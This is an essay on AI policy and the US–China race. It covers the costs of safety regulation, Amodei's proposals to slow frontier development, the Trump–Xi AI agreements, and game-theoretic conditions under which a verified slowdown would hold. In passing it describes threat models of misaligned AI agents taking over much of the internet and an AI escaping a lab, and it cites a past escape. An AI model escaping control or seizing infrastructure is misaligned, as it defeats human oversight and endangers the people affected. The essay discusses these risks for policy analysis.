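Opponents of AI regulation often say it would make the United States lose to China. Alexander tested this claim against the safety laws that states and federal advocates were proposing in 2025. These laws would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

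He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. OpenAI's next major model would probably cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity raised the true figure to about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for future rules on outside audits and tracking chips. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

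Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If each equal multiple of compute adds the same amount of time, rules that raised training costs by 2 per cent would shorten that lead by only three to six days, and rules that raised them by half would shorten it by about two to four months. By comparison, he thinks export policy could change the American advantage severalfold.

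Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Scott Alexander's premises but objects to measuring rules by their direct cost. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which makes up about 2.5 per cent of staff but slows the company by much more, because other employees have to wait for its approval. Safety rules could similarly slow research by adding meetings and approvals, and might discourage talented people from joining. The post also questions Alexander's assumption that China is content to follow. China's government can redirect money quickly, and could start racing for superintelligence if it came to believe in it.

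The objection is strongest when AI companies are automating their research. A company can train its next model while outsiders test the last one, so a month of testing before release doesn't have to delay progress by a month. But in a fast transition, some of the greatest dangers come from models that companies use internally. Rules covering those models would delay the research itself, and if research were moving at 10 times today's pace, a one-month delay would lose as much progress as a ten-month delay would today. Alexander's figures apply to modest rules in a fairly slow transition, and don't show that stricter rules would cause little delay.

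#### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI development. He first wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, with the same access as employees. Democracies would then agree among themselves on limits to the pace of AI, and coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. He fears a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and thinks even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

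But according to Bauschard, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. The American lead is about seven months, so by his argument the United States cannot gain even one extra year without a longer lead or China's help. This explains why he combines slowing down with export controls. The 12-to-24-month lead his company hopes to secure would provide almost exactly the time he wants.

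The limit may be less strict than he suggests. If Chinese companies depend on learning from American models, they will slow down when those models improve more slowly, and the United States could slow by more than seven months before losing its lead. The seven-month limit would still hold if Chinese companies can advance just as quickly alone. Nobody will know which is true until American companies slow down or cut off access, so a cautious government would slow development gradually and monitor the gap.

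Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself, because he warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is partly unfair, since a person can think that control might fail and also worry about who would have power if it didn't. Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided them. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks for a specific capability gap. Scoring slightly higher on a general test doesn't make an AI a serious threat, but being able to break into American weapons systems undetected does.

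#### How the government responded

Trump rejected the proposal within hours. He said that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He then wrote that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about opposition to AI and data centres (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). China's Foreign Ministry objected to the call in Amodei's essay for continued restrictions on Chinese access to technology.

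On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a White House accord with the leaders of six companies, including Amodei. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place.

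The companies have since agreed to appoint auditors by 31 December and set minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. This agreement resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but it doesn't address the pace of AI development and states no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for binding laws. Its principles include compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still opposes a halt, partly because he believes developers can make AI safe. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises him for asserting this optimism without arguing for it. Congress is also an obstacle to such laws. In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described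 major safety laws as unlikely before a serious incident.

A speed limit would stop American companies from turning a lead of months into a lead of years, which is the main way they could gain a decisive advantage. Anyone who puts k and c near one should oppose it. Someone who puts c at 0.5 and thinks more time would help should support it, provided China doesn't overtake the United States in the meantime. Evidence that developers could reliably detect and correct misalignment would weaken the case for a limit, and another escape like the one in July would strengthen it.

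### Agreement with China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed on two modest measures: a regular dialogue between their governments on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council described the measures in nearly the same words, except that the White House preferred the term "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Neither government said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

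The obvious model for an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing is the one that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline would be useful even if the two countries were racing. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, China could mistake it for an attack by the US government. A call might prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials took it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

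The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained what level of involvement would be enough or how anyone would check. A commander who approved hundreds of AI recommendations an hour would technically be involved. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a similar but narrower pledge about nuclear weapons.

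Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super", but gave no details, KJZZ reported. In September, he had dismissed the need for such guardrails. He and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far, they have not agreed to anything that would slow AI development in either country.

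#### When both sides would keep a bargain

Whether a real limit could hold depends on how bad each side thinks coming second would be. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, disaster is worth 0, and seeing the rival win safely is worth L. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 40 per cent if both countries race, 30 per cent if only one races, and 10 per cent if both slow down. If disaster is avoided, a country that races alone always wins, and two countries that behave alike each have an even chance of winning.

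If both countries slow down, each has an expected value of 0.9 × (1 + L) / 2. A country that secretly races while the other slows has an expected value of 0.7, so cheating has a higher expected value only if L is below about 0.56. If L is higher, meaning each country could live fairly well with the other's victory, both would keep the agreement without inspectors, because racing would only add danger.

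Suppose each country thinks the other's victory would be terrible and sets L at 0.2. Both would still prefer a mutual slowdown, worth 0.54, to a mutual race, worth 0.36, but each would be tempted to cheat. If detection leads straight back to a mutual race, inspectors have to catch cheating at least 47 per cent of the time to remove the temptation. Imperfect verification can therefore be useful, but it has to be quick, since a country that detects cheating after its rival has superintelligence may be unable to respond.

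Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much power, and governments could count the chips inside them. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, or to detect an algorithm that needs fewer of them. Alexander points out that devices for tracking chips could help both to stop smuggling under current export controls and to monitor a future agreement to pause.

#### Containing China first

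Some advocates of a deal want the United States to contain China first and negotiate verified limits afterwards. Anthropic argues that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because it would then have more influence over China. A large lead would also make cheating by China less dangerous, because China would need longer to catch up.

But China would have less reason to sign an agreement that froze development while the United States was two years ahead, because it would keep China in second place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar problem. It limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections,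 but not if it insists on keeping them permanently.

A better opening might be an agreement that doesn't lock in the gap between the two countries, such as a shared rule against letting AI design its successors without human supervision. The leader would give up the chance to pull far ahead, and the follower would give up a shortcut to catching up. The case for such an agreement gets stronger as c falls, because a country gains nothing from winning if it can't control what it has built.

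### Who gains from talk of a race

Companies have used the race to argue for policies they want. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies had no legal right to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI also asked for federal rules that would override state laws on AI.

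People do not always worry about China when doing so would cost them money. Astral Codex Ten notes that Nvidia has lobbied to sell advanced chips to China, and that David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, opposed both safety regulation and strict chip controls. Amodei has interests too, since restrictions on distillation would protect Anthropic's models from cheaper competitors. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's call for a slowdown as marketing before Anthropic's public share sale.

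Companies' financial interests are a reason to check what they say against other evidence, but they don't show that there is no race. We can't tell whether export controls work by looking at who profits, because a chipmaker gains if people believe the controls are useless and its rivals in Washington gain if people believe they are essential.

In the late 1950s the US Air Force, its suppliers and politicians such as John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs settled the question by 1961, showing that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union was building missiles, however, and later caught up. For AI, the equivalents of those photographs are tests by independent evaluators, estimates of compute and evidence of what China is spending on superintelligence.

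### Choosing among eight possible worlds

Governments have to decide before they know which premises are true. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman offer a way to do this using three questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off, whether followers can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. The table applies the arguments about lead time and control to each world.

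| AI progress and copying | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | A lead could be decisive, so chip controls and a verified agreement both matter greatly | The United States has time for safety and should avoid provoking a race |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Nobody keeps a lead for long, so secure laboratories and an agreement matter most | Both countries can slow down cheaply, but must guard against theft |
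| Progress levels off, hard to copy | The leader gains industries and some military advantage | The leader gains mainly from selling its AI widely |
| Progress levels off, easy to copy | The country that uses AI best gains most, so engineers and factories matter | Trade and wide adoption matter more than having the best model |

A policy can be worth adopting even if the conditions that favor it are unlikely. Suppose tight export controls would bring a gain of 10 units if superintelligence arrives and is hard to copy, and a loss of 2 units in sales and goodwill otherwise. The controls would break even if the probability of meeting both conditions were one in six. If each condition had a 50% chance and the two were independent, that probability would be one in four, and the controls would be worthwhile, with an expected value of 1 unit. But if they also raised the risk of war enough to add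 a loss of 4 units in every case, the expected value would fall to −3.

Some measures look worthwhile in nearly every scenario. Better security protects any lead a country has, and it keeps dangerous models from criminals even if there is no lead. An incident channel costs almost nothing. Abandoning safety tests helps only if superintelligence is near, copying is hard, China is close behind and the AI turns out to be safe without them.

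The last condition shows that the three questions leave out whether people can control superintelligence. Adding that question would double the number of worlds. Strange Loop Canon uses five uncertainties, including the difficulty of alignment, and gives each four levels, which makes 1,024 worlds. Its author had Claude choose the probabilities and doesn't claim they are accurate. A longer list is more complete but harder to use. For most decisions, it is enough to find the two or three uncertainties that would change the choice and say in advance what evidence would settle them.

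The evidence from 2026 makes faster progress look more likely. It is less informative about copying, because Chinese companies have roughly kept up so far but may depend on American models. A lag that grew to a year after the United States restricted access to those models would favour the top row. If Chinese companies matched a major American advance within weeks, the case for relying on a lead would be much weaker.

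### Other countries, researchers and donors

Countries outside the race cannot choose who leads, but they can avoid depending on which country does. China has been courting them with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it even if relations worsen. But it still needs chips, and under the American rule of November, a Brazilian company may now need a licence for advanced chips that an American company could bring to Brazil without one. Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he follows through, Brazil could find it hard to get chips through either Brazilian or American companies.

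The best policy for countries that don't lead in AI depends on how fast the transition is. If it is slow, a country like Brazil should train engineers and buy from both leading countries, because wide use of AI will bring most of the gains. If it is fast, Brazil may need guaranteed access before the leader gets too far ahead, but it has little to bargain with alone. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have much more, since nobody can make the best chips without them. They could ask for access to the best models or a say in safety rules in return for helping with export controls. Their influence will probably be greatest before AI can design substitutes for what they sell.

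Countries that see little difference between an American and a Chinese lead still have a lot to lose if humans lose control of AI. Middle powers could fund safety research, offer neutral inspectors for a US–China agreement, and report incidents the rivals would prefer to hide. These measures cost much less than building a leading model and are useful whichever country leads.

A researcher who joins a leading company to improve its models is betting that its country should be further ahead and that faster progress will not do more harm than good. Work on detecting deception in AI, securing model weights or verifying agreements depends less on those beliefs. Its main risk is that companies use the results as a reason to go faster. Researchers can reduce that risk by publishing safety methods openly and withholding details that mainly improve performance.

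Donors can use the formula to make a rough comparison. With the invented numbers used earlier, a one-point rise in the chance that humans keep control, whoever leads, is worth about 1. Even if d is 80, changing which country leads is worth about 10 in total, so a one-point rise in the chance that the better country leads is worth only 0.1. Donors are also unlikely to affect who leads, because companies spend tens of billions of dollars on training a model. Alexander estimated that METR was running on about $5 million a year in 2025, so a few million dollars could make a large difference to independent testing.

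A donor who thinks alignment is hopeless might do better to support a halt, while one who thinks it is already solved might do better to support checks on concentrated power. Inspectors need equipment that engineers have tested and governments trust, which could take years to develop. So a donor who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 should favour work that can produce results within months, such as audits of the companies closest to building them.
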